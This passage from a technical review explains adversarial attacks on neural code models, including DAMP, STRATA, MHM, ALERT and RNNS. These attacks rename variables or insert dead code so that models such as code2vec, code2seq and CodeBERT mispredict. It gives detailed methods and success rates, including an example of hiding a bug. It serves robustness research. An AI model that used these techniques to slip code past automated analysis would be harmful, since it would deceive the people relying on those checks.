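4. Rename the variable to each of these in turn, rejecting any name that another variable already has, and run the model. Stop if the prediction has changed as desired.
5. Otherwise, repeat from each new name until the search reaches its depth limit.

Yefet and colleagues describe v′ as a distribution over names, although its entries can be negative and need not add up to 1. In an untargeted attack, a candidate's entry is η(e′ · G) and the old name's entry is 1 + η(e · G). Because of the extra 1, a candidate's entry exceeds the old name's only if η times the candidate's first-order score exceeds 1. Apart from this extra 1, DAMP ranks names exactly as the linear score does. Yefet and colleagues prefer this to the nearest-token rule because it gives the best name for following the gradient directly. That is true of the estimated loss, but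 the actual loss can differ, which is the reason for step 4.

The paper does not optimise the choice of which variable to rename. A web summary by Yefet and colleagues describes starting with the variable whose embedding has the largest gradient and renaming two to four variables, but the paper's experiments rename one. A large gradient is only a rough guide, because the vocabulary must also contain a name in a suitable direction. Comparing the best scores of all the variables would account for both gradient size and the available names, and would add a few columns to the matrix product.

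DAMP also has a dead-code variant that leaves the existing names untouched. It declares an unused variable with a random name and then attacks that name. Adding `int upperhexdigits;` to the sorting function from the first section made code2vec predict `escape` with 100% probability. In a different function, renaming `elem` to `upperhexdigits` made the model predict `escape` instead of `contains`. Escaping text often involves hexadecimal digits, so the model probably learned the association from its training data.

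### How often DAMP succeeded

Yefet and colleagues tested DAMP on three models. For code2vec, they used Java methods from a collection of more than 16 million, taken from 9,500 popular projects. The other two models, GGNN and GNN-FiLM, represent a program as a graph and pass information between neighbouring nodes. Their task was to fill a blank in C# code with the right variable out of at most five that would compile. The data came from 29 projects. All the attacked examples were ones that the model had first answered correctly. These are the success rates of the untargeted attacks, in per cent:

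| Model and change | DAMP | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| code2vec, one renamed variable | 94.0 | 65.9 |
| code2vec, one unused variable | 78.2 | 45.1 |
| GGNN, one renamed variable | 42.0 | 3.8 |
| GNN-FiLM, one renamed variable | 16.5 | 4.4 |

The random attacks had as many attempts as DAMP, which was at most six on code2vec because the search kept two names at each of two levels. Random names changed the prediction in about two cases out of three, so most of DAMP's 94% success rate reflects how fragile code2vec was rather than the benefit of using the gradient. Code2vec had to pick one of about 200,000 method names, and any name except the correct one counted as an error.

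For the graph models, random changes did almost nothing, and the gradient made a much larger relative difference. These models build a name's embedding from its letters, so DAMP chose letters instead of whole names. In one example, after DAMP renamed the variable `destination` to `scsqbhj` in one method, GGNN filled a blank in another method with `SourceType` instead of `DestinationType`. These two have the same type, so the code would compile with the bug. The renamed variable was never the correct answer or the attacker's target.

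Yefet and colleagues suggest that code2vec was more vulnerable because it has fewer layers, more parameters and far more possible answers. Their data can't separate these explanations, because the models also differed in task, programming language and treatment of names. The two graph models are easier to compare because they shared the same task and data. GNN-FiLM resisted the attack better than GGNN, even though DAMP had ten gradient steps against GNN-FiLM and only three against GGNN.

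Targeted attacks were harder. Across ten randomly chosen target method names, DAMP's success rate on code2vec averaged 38.5%, ranging from 17.2% for `clear` to 89.6% for `mergeFrom`, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of 89%. A simple statistical attack, which chose the variable names that occurred most exclusively in methods with the target name in the training data, averaged 28.2%. It beat DAMP on four of the ten targets, including `mergeFrom` (91.0%) and `run` (59.1% against 48.5%). Using the target itself as the variable's new name, or a name with a similar embedding, succeeded in only 10.6% of cases. Much of what the gradient finds in code2vec therefore seems to be which variable names occur with which method names in the training data, and an attacker with a copy of that data can count these co-occurrences directly.

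On the graph models, targeted attacks succeeded in 31.0% of cases for GGNN and 12.4% for GNN-FiLM.

### Gradients in a larger set of changes

*Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020) includes renaming in a broader attack built from eight changes meant to preserve behaviour. Among them are renaming a local variable, a parameter or a field, and adding a print statement. Most of the changes leave a hole where a name or a string has to go. In the swap function, renaming `temp` produces a program with the same hole in two places. The attack fills the hole with a placeholder token, averages the gradient over all occurrences of the hole, takes one step and picks the token with the largest entry. Averaging instead of summing doesn't change which token scores best, because it divides all the scores for a hole by the same number. Different holes must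 receive different tokens so that the attack doesn't merge two variables.

DAMP computes the gradient at the old name, while Ramakrishnan and colleagues compute it at the placeholder, so the two methods can choose different names for the same variable.

They attacked code2seq and a recurrent network, called seq2seq, that processes the program as a sequence of word pieces. Both models predict method names, and had F1 scores of 41.4 and 37.8 on a collection of Java methods. The table gives the drop in F1 from a single change, when the attack filled the hole at random and when it used the gradient:

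| Change | seq2seq, random | seq2seq, gradient | code2seq, random | code2seq, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a local variable | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Rename a parameter | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Rename a field | 2.3 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Add dead code | 4.0 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Add a print statement | 2.7 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 10.2 |

For local variables and parameters, nearly all the damage came from the gradient's choice of name. The effects are far smaller than DAMP's 94%, but F1 gives partial credit, and these scores cover the whole test set, including methods that the model had already named wrongly. The attack also chose its variable at random and had only one attempt at the name. Letting it pick the most damaging of the eight changes for each program made it much stronger, lowering F1 to 23.3 for seq2seq and 24.6 for code2seq.

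Dead code did more harm than renaming a local variable here, whereas renaming did more harm in the DAMP experiments. Yefet and colleagues suggested that renaming works better because it changes several places at once. The statement added in this attack is longer, though, because it wraps the unused variable in a condition that is never true, so the model receives several new tokens besides the name.

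### Choosing the place as well as the name

Ramakrishnan and colleagues used the gradient to choose a name but left the choice of variable to chance. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, set out to optimise both. They describe an attack with two sets of unknowns. For every position in the program, z_i is 1 if the attack changes the token there and 0 if it does not. The one-hot vector u_i records which token replaces it. If P_i is the original token, also as a one-hot vector, the new token is

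(1 − z_i) P_i + z_i u_i.

All occurrences of a variable share the same choice and count as one site, and the attacker may change at most k sites.

If z_i and the entries of u_i must each be 0 or 1, the attack has to search an enormous number of combinations. Srikant and colleagues make the problem continuous by allowing any value between 0 and 1. A position can then hold half of `a` and half of `argc`, the halfway point from the first section that no program text produces. The method takes a gradient step on these fractions, then moves them to the nearest values that satisfy the constraints. The token fractions at each site must add up to 1, and the site fractions must add up to at most k. Finally, the method samples actual sites and tokens, using the fractions as probabilities.

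Two refinements helped. The first optimises the sites and the tokens in turn, holding one fixed while changing the other. This reached its best result in three rounds, while changing both together took about ten. The second, randomised smoothing, is useful because the loss is rugged, so the slope at one point can be a poor guide to the surrounding area. Smoothing replaces the loss with its average over ten randomly chosen nearby points and follows the gradient of that average.

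Srikant and colleagues attacked a seq2seq model with six of the earlier changes, on 2,800 Python and 2,300 Java functions that the model had named perfectly. Their success rate is the share of correctly predicted words that became wrong, so it isn't comparable with DAMP's share of whole predictions. The results in per cent were:

| Attack | Python, 1 site | Python, 5 sites | Java, 1 site | Java, 5 sites |
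|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sites, names by gradient | 19.87 | 37.50 | 22.93 | 33.16 |
| Sites and names optimised in turn | 23.16 | 43.53 | 25.95 | 33.41 |
| The same with smoothing | 30.25 | 51.68 | 29.08 | 40.53 |

The paper reports a 52% relative improvement, from 19.87 to 30.25. Choosing the site accounts for 3.3 of those 10.4 points, and smoothing accounts for the other 7.1 by giving a better estimate of the slope. With five sites in Java, choosing them added almost nothing, perhaps because five random sites already cover much of a short function.

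One of their Python examples is a method called `__call__`, which takes the parameters `*a` and `**ka`. Renaming a randomly chosen variable, `key`, to `save` left the model's prediction at `call`. The optimised attack renamed `*a` to `*copies` instead, which also failed. With smoothing, it renamed the same parameter to `*datetime`, and the model predicted `create`. This renaming is safe because callers cannot pass a starred parameter by name.

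Choosing both sites and tokens at random had a success rate of 0 in all these experiments. This is hard to reconcile with the drops of up to 4 F1 points that Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured from random choices in a similar model, and it contrasts even more with the 65.9% for random names on code2vec. A random baseline from one of these papers is therefore weak evidence about another model.

The success rates also reflect changes other than renaming. When Srikant and colleagues replaced all variable and parameter names with placeholders in both the training and the test programs, the success rate at five sites stayed about the same, so field names and inserted code were evidently enough to produce much of the effect. Srikant and colleagues also assume that the attacker can change the class in which a field is defined.

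None of the code models in these experiments was a transformer, so the success rates apply to an earlier generation of models. According to *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), later researchers added embedding gradients to the random-sampling attack of Zhang, Li and colleagues to help it select names. The attack in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) doesn't use gradients. It takes candidate names from other people's code, tries them on the victim model and greedily keeps the renaming that lowers its attack score most.

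## Why do names with large embeddings mislead some models most?

The first-order score favours tokens with long embeddings. STRATA, the attack by Springer and colleagues, chooses new names by embedding length alone, without using the gradient. Its main target is code2seq, the method-name model that adds up the vectors of the words, or tokens, in a name.

### How an embedding gets its length

Embeddings start out random, and each training step adjusts only those of tokens in the current batch of programs, so a rare token's embedding seldom changes. In java-large, a collection of 16 million Java methods, the rarest tokens in code2seq's vocabulary occur fewer than 150 times and the most common more than 100 million times. When Springer and colleagues compared the embeddings before and after training, 90% had moved by less than 0.05. The other 10%, which belonged to more frequent tokens, had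 moved much further and become noticeably longer.

The most common tokens, such as `get`, `set`, `string` and `void`, are exceptions to this pattern. They have small embeddings, and Springer and colleagues suggest that they occur too often to help the model tell methods apart.

Word vectors for ordinary text behave similarly. In *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words* (2015), more frequent month names had longer vectors. The exception was "may", which was by far the most frequent and had the shortest vector. Most occurrences of "may" are presumably the verb, and when a word appears in different contexts, training moves its vector in different directions. Suppose ten training steps each move an embedding by 0.1. If all ten point the same way, the embedding moves by 1. If they are at right angles to one another, it moves by √10 × 0.1 ≈ 0.32, and if they cancel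 in pairs, it ends up where it started.

A word vector's length reflects more than the word's frequency. *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* (2015) created artificial variants of real words, each half as frequent as the one before. If one word had a longer vector than another at the same frequency, it usually had the longer vector at other shared frequencies too. Part of this difference may come from how informative each word is. *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (2022) links a vector's squared length to how strongly the word changes the probabilities of the words around it.

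A name with a long embedding could then mislead code2seq because it moves the model's input a long way, and because it may also be a strong clue to a wrong answer. STRATA's results provide some evidence on both explanations.

### The attack

STRATA works as follows:

1. Choose one local variable at random.
2. Draw a token at random from a list prepared in advance. In the white-box version, the list contains the n tokens with the longest embeddings. In the black-box version, it contains the n most frequent tokens in the training data or in a similar collection of code.
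3. Build a new name from one or more such tokens, make sure it doesn't conflict with another name, and rename the variable.

The attack renames variables without running the victim model on the program. In one example, a method multiplies the integers in a list and stores the result in a variable called `product`. Code2seq predicted the method name `product`, but after the attack renamed the variable to `identify`, it predicted `getIdentify`.

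The black-box list works because most tokens that are frequent enough also have long embeddings. The list includes `get` and the other exceptions with short embeddings, but they are too few to weaken the attack much.

The length of the list matters. For the model trained on java-small, a collection of about 700,000 methods, the best lists had 1,000 tokens by embedding length and 1,800 by frequency, out of 71,766. Springer and colleagues tried many lengths and kept the ones that lowered the victim's F1 most, so the black-box version used some feedback from the victim. This seems to have mattered little, since lists from other collections also worked. Against the java-large model, a frequency list from java-small lowered F1 to 39.7, and the model's own list lowered it to 38.7.

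### Adding up five words

Code2seq adds up the embeddings of at most five tokens per name and ignores any others. Springer and colleagues tried names made of one token, five different tokens, or five copies of the same token.

If a token's embedding has length 2, five copies add up to a vector of length 10, the longest sum that five vectors of length 2 can have. Five different embeddings of length 2, all at right angles, add up to a vector of length √(5 × 2²) = √20 ≈ 4.47. Embeddings that partly cancel give an even shorter sum.

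Changing a name shifts the input by at least the difference in length between the old and new embeddings. If the old name's embedding has length 2, a new one of the same length may shift the input by anything from 0 to 4. A new embedding of length 10 shifts it by at least 8, whatever its direction.

Such a shift can do damage in the next step of code2seq. Like code2vec, the model joins each path's vector to those of the names at its two ends. It then multiplies the result by a weight matrix and applies tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Alon and colleagues describe no step that rescales the sums beforehand.

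Consider one entry of the output, with made-up numbers. The original name contributes 0.2 to it, and the path contributes either 0.5 or −0.5, depending on the code's structure:

| Name's contribution | Output if the path contributes 0.5 | Output if the path contributes −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original name, 0.2 | 0.60 | −0.29 |
| One new token, −0.4 | 0.10 | −0.72 |
| Five copies of it, −2.0 | −0.91 | −0.99 |

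The output clearly depends on the path with the original name or a single new token, but with five copies of that token it is close to −1 for both paths. A long enough name can thus outweigh the structure of the code as well as replace the information in the old name.

### How much does length contribute?

Springer and colleagues trained code2seq on java-small, on java-large and on java-medium, which has 4 million methods. They attacked all three models on the same test set, leaving out methods with no local variable to rename. That left about 40,000 of 57,000 methods. The table gives F1, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

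| New name | java-small | java-medium | java-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original program) | 36.9 | 56.4 | 60.8 |
| One arbitrary token | 38.1 | 54.8 | 53.6 |
| One token with a long embedding | 36.2 | 51.3 | 54.2 |
| Five different arbitrary tokens | 35.0 | 53.1 | 54.7 |
| Five different tokens with long embeddings | 26.3 | 41.6 | 39.6 |
| Five copies of an arbitrary token | 31.0 | 49.2 | 48.8 |
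| Five copies of a token with a long embedding | 21.4 | 37.5 | 36.0 |
| Five copies of a frequent token | 23.1 | 34.5 | 38.8 |

Using five copies of a token with a large embedding as a name lowered a Python model's F1 from 31.3 to 15.3, although some of these renamings may have broken the program.

Comparing one copy of a token with five is the clearest test of the effect of vector length. Code2seq receives only the sum of a name's token embeddings, so using five copies makes the vector five times as long without changing its direction. On the java-large model, this alone lowered F1 from 54.2 to 36.0 for tokens with long embeddings. It also hurt performance with arbitrary tokens, most of whose embeddings had barely changed in training.

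Some of the damage therefore occurs even when the token is arbitrary. On java-small, five copies of an arbitrary token accounted for 5.9 of the 15.5 points lost under the full attack. On java-large, the 24.8-point loss consists of 7.2 points from replacing the original name with one arbitrary token, 4.8 from repeating that token, and 12.8 from choosing a token with a long embedding instead.

Choosing a long embedding made little difference when the name had only one token. On java-small it lowered F1 by 1.9 points more than an arbitrary token did, and on java-large it was slightly worse than an arbitrary one. A single trained embedding may not be long enough to overwhelm the rest of the input.

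Embedding length can't be the whole explanation either, because on java-medium frequent tokens did more damage than the tokens with the longest embeddings (34.5 against 37.5). The embeddings of frequent tokens also have well-trained directions, which the model has learned to associate with particular method names.

The targeted attacks support the same conclusion. STRATA tries to force a particular word into the predicted method name by repeating it five times in the variable's name. The attack succeeds if the word appears anywhere in the prediction. On the java-small model, it succeeded in 58.7% of cases for words with long embeddings, 52.8% for frequent words and 2.1% for arbitrary words. On java-large, the rates were 37.1%, 35.6% and 3.9%. Part of the gap arises because an arbitrary token is usually a rare word that the model would hardly ever put in a method name. Still, the model often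 copied words that had no connection with the code. On java-large, `thursday` succeeded as a target in 23.9% of cases and `combat` in 26.6%.

The choice of token appears less important when measured by how often the predicted name changes. On java-large, five copies of an arbitrary token changed the prediction in 77.3% of cases, compared with 86.3% for tokens with long embeddings. This measure counts any change, including one from a wrong name to another wrong name, so it is a weaker indicator of lost accuracy than F1.

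### Is STRATA stronger than the gradient attacks?

Springer and colleagues compare STRATA with the attacks of Ramakrishnan and colleagues, who used gradients to fill holes in a program. The two groups trained separate code2seq models on java-small data, with baseline F1 scores of 36.9 and 41.4, so the comparison uses the share of the baseline that remains after each attack:

| Attack | Remaining share of baseline F1 |
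|---|---|
| Gradient, most damaging of eight changes | 59.4% |
| STRATA, tokens with long embeddings | 74.4% |
| Gradient, added print statement | 75.3% |
| STRATA, frequent tokens | 77.2% |
| Gradient, added try-catch statement | 81.2% |
| Gradient, renamed local variable | 93.9% |

The white-box version of STRATA leads the print statement by less than one percentage point, which is too small a gap to rank them because the results come from different models and baselines. The black-box version is slightly behind the print statement, and both versions are well behind the attack that can choose among eight changes.

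The STRATA figures in this table come from the revised paper. An earlier version gave 58.0% for the white-box attack. That is 21.4 divided by 36.9, which leaves out all methods without a local variable. Including methods that the attack cannot change would raise the percentage, which may explain the revision.

STRATA left 74.4% of the baseline F1, compared with 93.9% for gradient-based renaming, but STRATA put five copies of a token in each hole while the gradient attack put in only one token. With a single token, STRATA lowered F1 only from 36.9 to 36.2, which is 98.1% of the baseline. At equal name length, the gradient attack therefore did about three times as much relative damage, even though STRATA's figure covers only methods that it could attack. A fairer comparison would let the gradient attack repeat its token five times too.

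Springer and colleagues also ran both kinds of attack on one model with a baseline F1 of 36.3. Gradient-based changes lowered the F1 to 24.3, and STRATA lowered it to 21.2. STRATA is thus at least competitive with gradient-based attacks when it can use long names.

STRATA's clearest advantage is speed. After less than five minutes of preparation, it produced 20,000 adversarial examples within seconds on a 24-core machine without a graphics processor. The gradient attack took several hours on the same machine.

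### Would it work on a transformer?

The first reason for doubt is a result from Springer and colleagues' own attack on a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a program as a sequence in both directions. Its embeddings showed the same rise and fall in length with token frequency, but tokens with long embeddings misled it no more than random tokens did. Springer and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because code2seq adds embeddings together, but they acknowledge that they haven't fully explained the effect.

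Transformers don't add up the tokens of a name either. Each token has its own row in the input, so a name that repeats one token five times takes up five rows of ordinary length. Repetition might still matter because it makes the input longer. If a variable occurs three times, replacing a one-token name with a five-token name adds 12 rows, all of which take part in attention. Yang and colleagues note that an extremely long name can change the output of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT because it splits into many tokens.

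Transformers also rescale their vectors. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides the results by their standard deviation, usually before a learned adjustment. The vector (2, 0, −2, 0) becomes (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0). A vector five times as long, (10, 0, −10, 0), becomes the same vector, so its extra length has no effect.

Length can still matter a little if the model adds a position embedding before it normalises. With a position embedding of (0, 1, 0, −1), the two vectors become:

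| Token embedding | Sum with position | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, −2, 0) | (2, 1, −2, −1) | (1.26, 0.63, −1.26, −0.63) |
| (10, 0, −10, 0) | (10, 1, −10, −1) | (1.41, 0.14, −1.41, −0.14) |

The longer embedding now hides most of the position information, but the total length after normalisation is the same in both rows. code2seq has no such limit, so a name with a large embedding can dominate the whole sum.

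*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Normalisation reduced the variance in the lengths of its token embeddings from 0.19 to 0.00. The first attention layer could still distinguish frequent tokens from rare ones, so the directions of the embeddings must also carry information about frequency.

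GPT-2 also shows a different relation between frequency and length. Kamoda and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.63 between a token's frequency and the variance of its embedding's entries, which grows with the embedding's length, so rare tokens tend to have longer embeddings. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) cites a negative correlation between frequency and length for BERT, whose design CodeBERT largely follows. On a model with this negative correlation, STRATA's two lists would contain quite different tokens, and frequency could not substitute for length.

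One likely cause is that GPT-2 and BERT use the same embedding table both to read tokens and to predict them. To predict a token, the model computes a score for every row of the table and turns the scores into probabilities. Training therefore adjusts every row, including those of tokens that don't occur in the current text. This moves the embeddings of rare tokens away from their initial values, which they stay close to in code2seq.

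Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared shared and separate embedding tables in versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model, after 10,000 training steps. In the shared table, embedding length rose with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text, then fell. This resembles the curve in code2seq, but lengths in the separate output table followed the same pattern, so the pattern seems to come from predicting tokens rather than reading them. In the separate input table, nearly all embeddings had lengths between 0.8 and 1.0, regardless of frequency. Those embeddings had barely moved from their starting values, and the relation may change later in training.

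According to Lopardo and colleagues, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 each use one table for both input and output embeddings, whereas Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the larger Qwen3 models use separate tables. A result for CodeBERT may therefore not apply to these newer, larger models.

The embeddings of rare tokens sometimes move more during training than those of frequent tokens. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tracked embeddings through the later stages of training and measured how far they moved from their average positions. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, frequent tokens moved less, with a correlation between frequency and movement of about −0.5. Pythia has separate input and output embedding tables, so sharing one table cannot be the only reason. In two EuroBERT models, the correlations were only about −0.2 and 0.1.

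None of these studies renamed variables, and there seems to be no published test of STRATA's selection by embedding length on a transformer for code. To separate the effect of embedding length from the effects of repetition and familiarity, such a test would need to compare names with the same number of tokens and similar frequencies but different embedding lengths.

The tokens that most disrupt large language models may be ones they have hardly seen in training. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) uses embedding weights and the tokeniser's settings to find such tokens, which can make a model produce garbled or invented text. STRATA instead relies on tokens that code2seq has seen often enough to learn well.

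## How can an attack search for names without access to the model's weights?

STRATA's frequency list works without access to the victim model, but it gives the same names for every program. A gradient attack chooses names for each program but needs the model's weights. An attacker who can only run the model and read its probabilities can still choose names for each program by renaming a variable, running the model and checking whether the probability of the correct label fell. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* calls this the score-based black-box setting. The attacker has to know the correct label, as someone hiding a bug would.

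Searching without the weights is difficult because each run of the victim model tests only one name, whereas a single backward pass scores every name in the vocabulary. The attacks in this section, MHM, ALERT and RNNS, differ mainly in how they choose the few hundred names to test.

### MHM: a random walk through names

Zhang, Li and colleagues published MHM, the Metropolis–Hastings Modifier, in 2020. Write p for the probability that the victim assigns to the correct label. MHM tries to draw renamed versions of a program at random, with a preference for those with a high 1 − p. Nobody can list all the versions, so it uses Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a random walk that needs only the ratio between two versions' values of 1 − p:

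1. Pick at random one of the variables or functions that the program defines.
2. Pick a new name at random from a vocabulary of identifiers, leaving out names that the program already defines.
3. Rename, run the victim and read the new probability p′.
4. Accept the renaming with probability min(1, (1 − p′)/(1 − p)). Otherwise go back to the previous version.
5. Repeat up to a set number of times, keeping accepted versions that the victim gets wrong.

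If p is 0.9 and a renaming lowers it to 0.8, the ratio is 0.2/0.1 = 2 and MHM always accepts. If the renaming raises p to 0.95, the ratio is 0.5 and MHM accepts half the time. Accepting some renamings that raise p lets the search leave a dead end. However, MHM becomes more likely to accept an increase of the same size as p falls. At p = 0.5, it accepts a renaming that raises p to 0.6 four times out of five, so it can easily undo progress just before the prediction would change.

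Zhang, Li and colleagues attacked two models that classify C and C++ programs by which of 104 exercises they solve, using 1,000 correctly classified programs for each model. MHM succeeded on 71.3% of programs with an LSTM, a recurrent network, and on 92.1% with ASTNN, which works on syntax trees. ASTNN was more accurate before the attack (98.2% against 92.9%), so higher accuracy on ordinary programs did not protect it in this test. In one successful attack, MHM renamed `sushu` to `maxindex`. The old name was a strong clue to the exercise because "sushu" is Chinese for "prime number", written in Latin letters.

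### ALERT: names that suit the context

ALERT tests far fewer names. Yang and colleagues get these names from the same pre-trained model they fine-tuned to make the victim model. A real attacker would have to know or guess which public model the victim was built from.

ALERT uses CodeBERT to suggest names by predicting masked tokens. For example, the tokeniser splits `index2dict` into `index`, `2` and `dict`. CodeBERT predicts likely tokens at each position, and ALERT combines them into new names, up to 60 for each occurrence of the variable. It then puts each new name into the program and computes its contextual embeddings, the vectors that the encoder produces after attention has mixed in the surrounding code. ALERT joins the vectors of the name's tokens end to end, measures their cosine similarity to those of the old name, and keeps the 30 most similar names. Finally, it merges the names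 from all occurrences and removes duplicates and invalid names.

ALERT decides which variable to rename first by replacing one occurrence at a time with a marker for unknown text and recording how far p falls. A variable's importance is the sum of these falls. If a variable occurs twice, and hiding the first occurrence lowers p from 0.80 to 0.75 while hiding the second lowers it to 0.70, its importance is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. Yang and colleagues compare this score to a gradient, and it resembles the summed gradient G from the third section. Computing the score takes one model run per occurrence, and it misses any effect that appears only when all occurrences change together.

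A greedy search then takes the variables in order of importance. It tests every candidate for the first variable and stops if one changes the prediction. If none does, it keeps the candidate with the lowest p and goes on to the next variable.

The greedy search never undoes a renaming. Suppose that renaming `a` to `x` lowers p to 0.70 and renaming it to `w` lowers p only to 0.75, but that `w` together with a new name for `b` would lower p to 0.40. The greedy search keeps `x` and never tests that pair. ALERT therefore falls back on a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of lists of renamings and recombines them. The first lists each contain one variable's best renaming from the greedy search. With probability 0.7, a new list takes its first part from one parent and the rest from another. Otherwise it copies one parent and changes one name at random. The lists that lower p most survive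 to the next round.

Yang and colleagues gave MHM the same candidate names as ALERT, so their comparison isolates the search method. The success rates in per cent were:

| Victim and task | MHM | Greedy search only | Full ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, defect detection | 35.66 | 49.42 | 53.62 |
| CodeBERT, clone detection | 20.05 | 23.20 | 27.79 |
| CodeBERT, authorship | 19.27 | 30.28 | 35.78 |
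| GraphCodeBERT, defect detection | 55.17 | 71.98 | 76.95 |
| GraphCodeBERT, clone detection | 3.42 | 6.75 | 7.96 |
| GraphCodeBERT, authorship | 32.11 | 46.79 | 61.47 |

The greedy search accounts for most of ALERT's success, and it needed 82.57% fewer queries than MHM. With the genetic algorithm added, ALERT needed 49.62% fewer. The genetic algorithm helped most for GraphCodeBERT on authorship, where it added 14.68 points.

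MHM does much better with its own vocabulary. Zhang, Ma and colleagues ran it that way against CodeBERT on authorship attribution, and it succeeded 64.70% of the time, compared with 34.98% for ALERT. The two papers trained separate victim models and may have used different settings for MHM, but ALERT's result was nearly the same in both (35.78% and 34.98%), so the larger choice of names is the most likely reason for MHM's improvement. ALERT accepts a somewhat lower success rate to get names that fit the code, a trade-off the next section examines.

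### RNNS: a large pool and a moving target

Zhang, Ma and colleagues wanted to search a large pool of names without testing most of them. Their attack, Representation Nearest Neighbor Search (RNNS), uses the results of earlier tests to predict which names are worth trying next.

The pool consists of variable names from real code. A parser extracts every variable in the task's dataset and removes duplicates. RNNS gets each name's vector from a name encoder, a model trained separately from the victim. Zhang, Ma and colleagues trained theirs to predict masked tokens in CodeSearchNet, a public collection of code. A name's vector is the mean of its tokens' vectors. If the encoder gives `sub` the vector (1.1, 0.1) and `total` the vector (0.7, 0.7), then `subtotal` gets (0.9, 0.4). Unlike the sum in code2seq, the mean does not grow when the same token vector appears more than once in a name.

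RNNS next ranks the program's variables. It renames each variable to each of 16 preset names, one to five characters long, and records the victim's probabilities each time. The variable's score is the variance of the 16 probabilities for each label, averaged over all labels. For example, with four preset names and two labels, if p is 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, the variance is 0.025 for both labels, so the score is 0.025.

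Variance measures how much the choice of new name matters, so it can miss variables whose old name matters. If the old name gave p = 0.9 and every preset name gives 0.6, the variance is zero and RNNS ranks the variable last, even though any of those names would lower p by 0.3. ALERT's importance score would probably place this variable near the top. The order may matter little in practice. *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ranking methods in a different search, and the average success rates of the best method and a random order differed by at most 2.04 points.

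### One update of the search seed

For each variable, RNNS maintains a search seed, the point in the encoder's space around which it looks for names. Let E(·) be the encoder's vector for a name, and let s be a running record of past movement, which starts at zero. The update has three steps:

Δe = E(current best name) − E(previous best name)

s ← (1 − α)s + αΔe

seed = E(current best name) + s

The constant α sets how much weight the latest movement gets, and Zhang, Ma and colleagues chose 0.2 after small trials.

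At the start, the current and previous names are both the old name, so the seed is the old name's vector and the first candidates are its nearest neighbours. Suppose the old name is `count`, with vector (1, 0), and the best name in the first round is `subtotal`, with vector (0.9, 0.4). Then Δe = (−0.1, 0.4). With no earlier movement, s = 0.2 × (−0.1, 0.4) = (−0.02, 0.08), and the new seed is (0.9, 0.4) + s = (0.88, 0.48). This seed is a little beyond `subtotal`, in the direction that just lowered p.

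RNNS then removes every name in the pool that differs too much from the old one. The cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) must be under 0.15, and the difference in length must be under 4 characters. Of the remaining names, it tests the 60 most similar to the seed. Here are four names with made-up vectors:

| Name | Vector | Cosine distance from `count` | Difference in length | Similarity to seed |
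|---|---|---|---|---|
| `amount` | (0.8, 0.45) | 0.13 | 1 | 1.00 |
| `num` | (1.2, 0.2) | 0.01 | 2 | 0.94 |
| `buffer` | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.36 | 1 | 0.93 |
| `number_of_items` | (0.9, 0.45) | 0.11 | 10 | 1.00 |

The distance limit rules out `buffer`, and the length limit rules out `number_of_items`. RNNS would try `amount` before `num`. It measures both limits from the original name each time, so the new name cannot drift far from it over many small steps.

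RNNS renames the variable to each of the 60 candidates and runs the victim model. It keeps a name whenever p reaches a new low, and it stops if the prediction changes. After six rounds, it keeps the best name found and moves on to the next variable. A variable can therefore take 16 + 6 × 60 = 376 queries.

If none of the 60 names in a round lowers p, the published RNNS algorithm leaves Δe unchanged and adds it to s again. In the example, s becomes (−0.036, 0.144) and the seed moves to (0.864, 0.544), slightly more than 0.15 from `count`. The search therefore continues in the same direction, towards the edge of the permitted region, although reversing might work better. If no name for a variable has lowered p yet, s is still zero, so the next round produces the same 60 names and wastes queries on them unless the implementation skips names it has already tested.

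### What the name encoder has to get right

The seed is useful only if the encoder's space matches the victim's behaviour. Names with similar vectors must have similar effects on p, and continuing in a direction that has lowered p must usually lower it again.

A gradient gives the slope in every direction of the victim model's embedding space, which may have 768 dimensions. By comparing two tested names, the attacker learns about only one direction, and in a different model's embedding space. Smoothing combines the directions of several steps so that one lucky name does not determine where the search goes, but it adds no information about directions the search has not tried.

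A partial match between the name encoder and the victim seems likely. According to Yang and colleagues, CodeBERT's pre-training also used CodeSearchNet and masked tokens, so names that occur in similar code should have similar vectors in both models. But fine-tuning can give the victim associations that the name encoder lacks. If `sushu` appeared mostly in solutions to one exercise in the fine-tuning data, that name may strongly affect the victim's output while `prime` hardly affects it, even if an encoder trained on other code places the two names close together.

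A high success rate doesn't prove that the spaces match, because even with a useless seed, RNNS would still test up to 60 real names per round and keep the best. Replacing the seed with a random choice among the permitted names would measure its contribution, but Zhang, Ma and colleagues don't report this test. Wen and colleagues gave several search methods the same candidates and measured an average success rate of 45.76% for RNNS and 45.14% for greedy search. But their version of RNNS combines its ranking of variables with a greedy search, so this comparison doesn't test the seed either.

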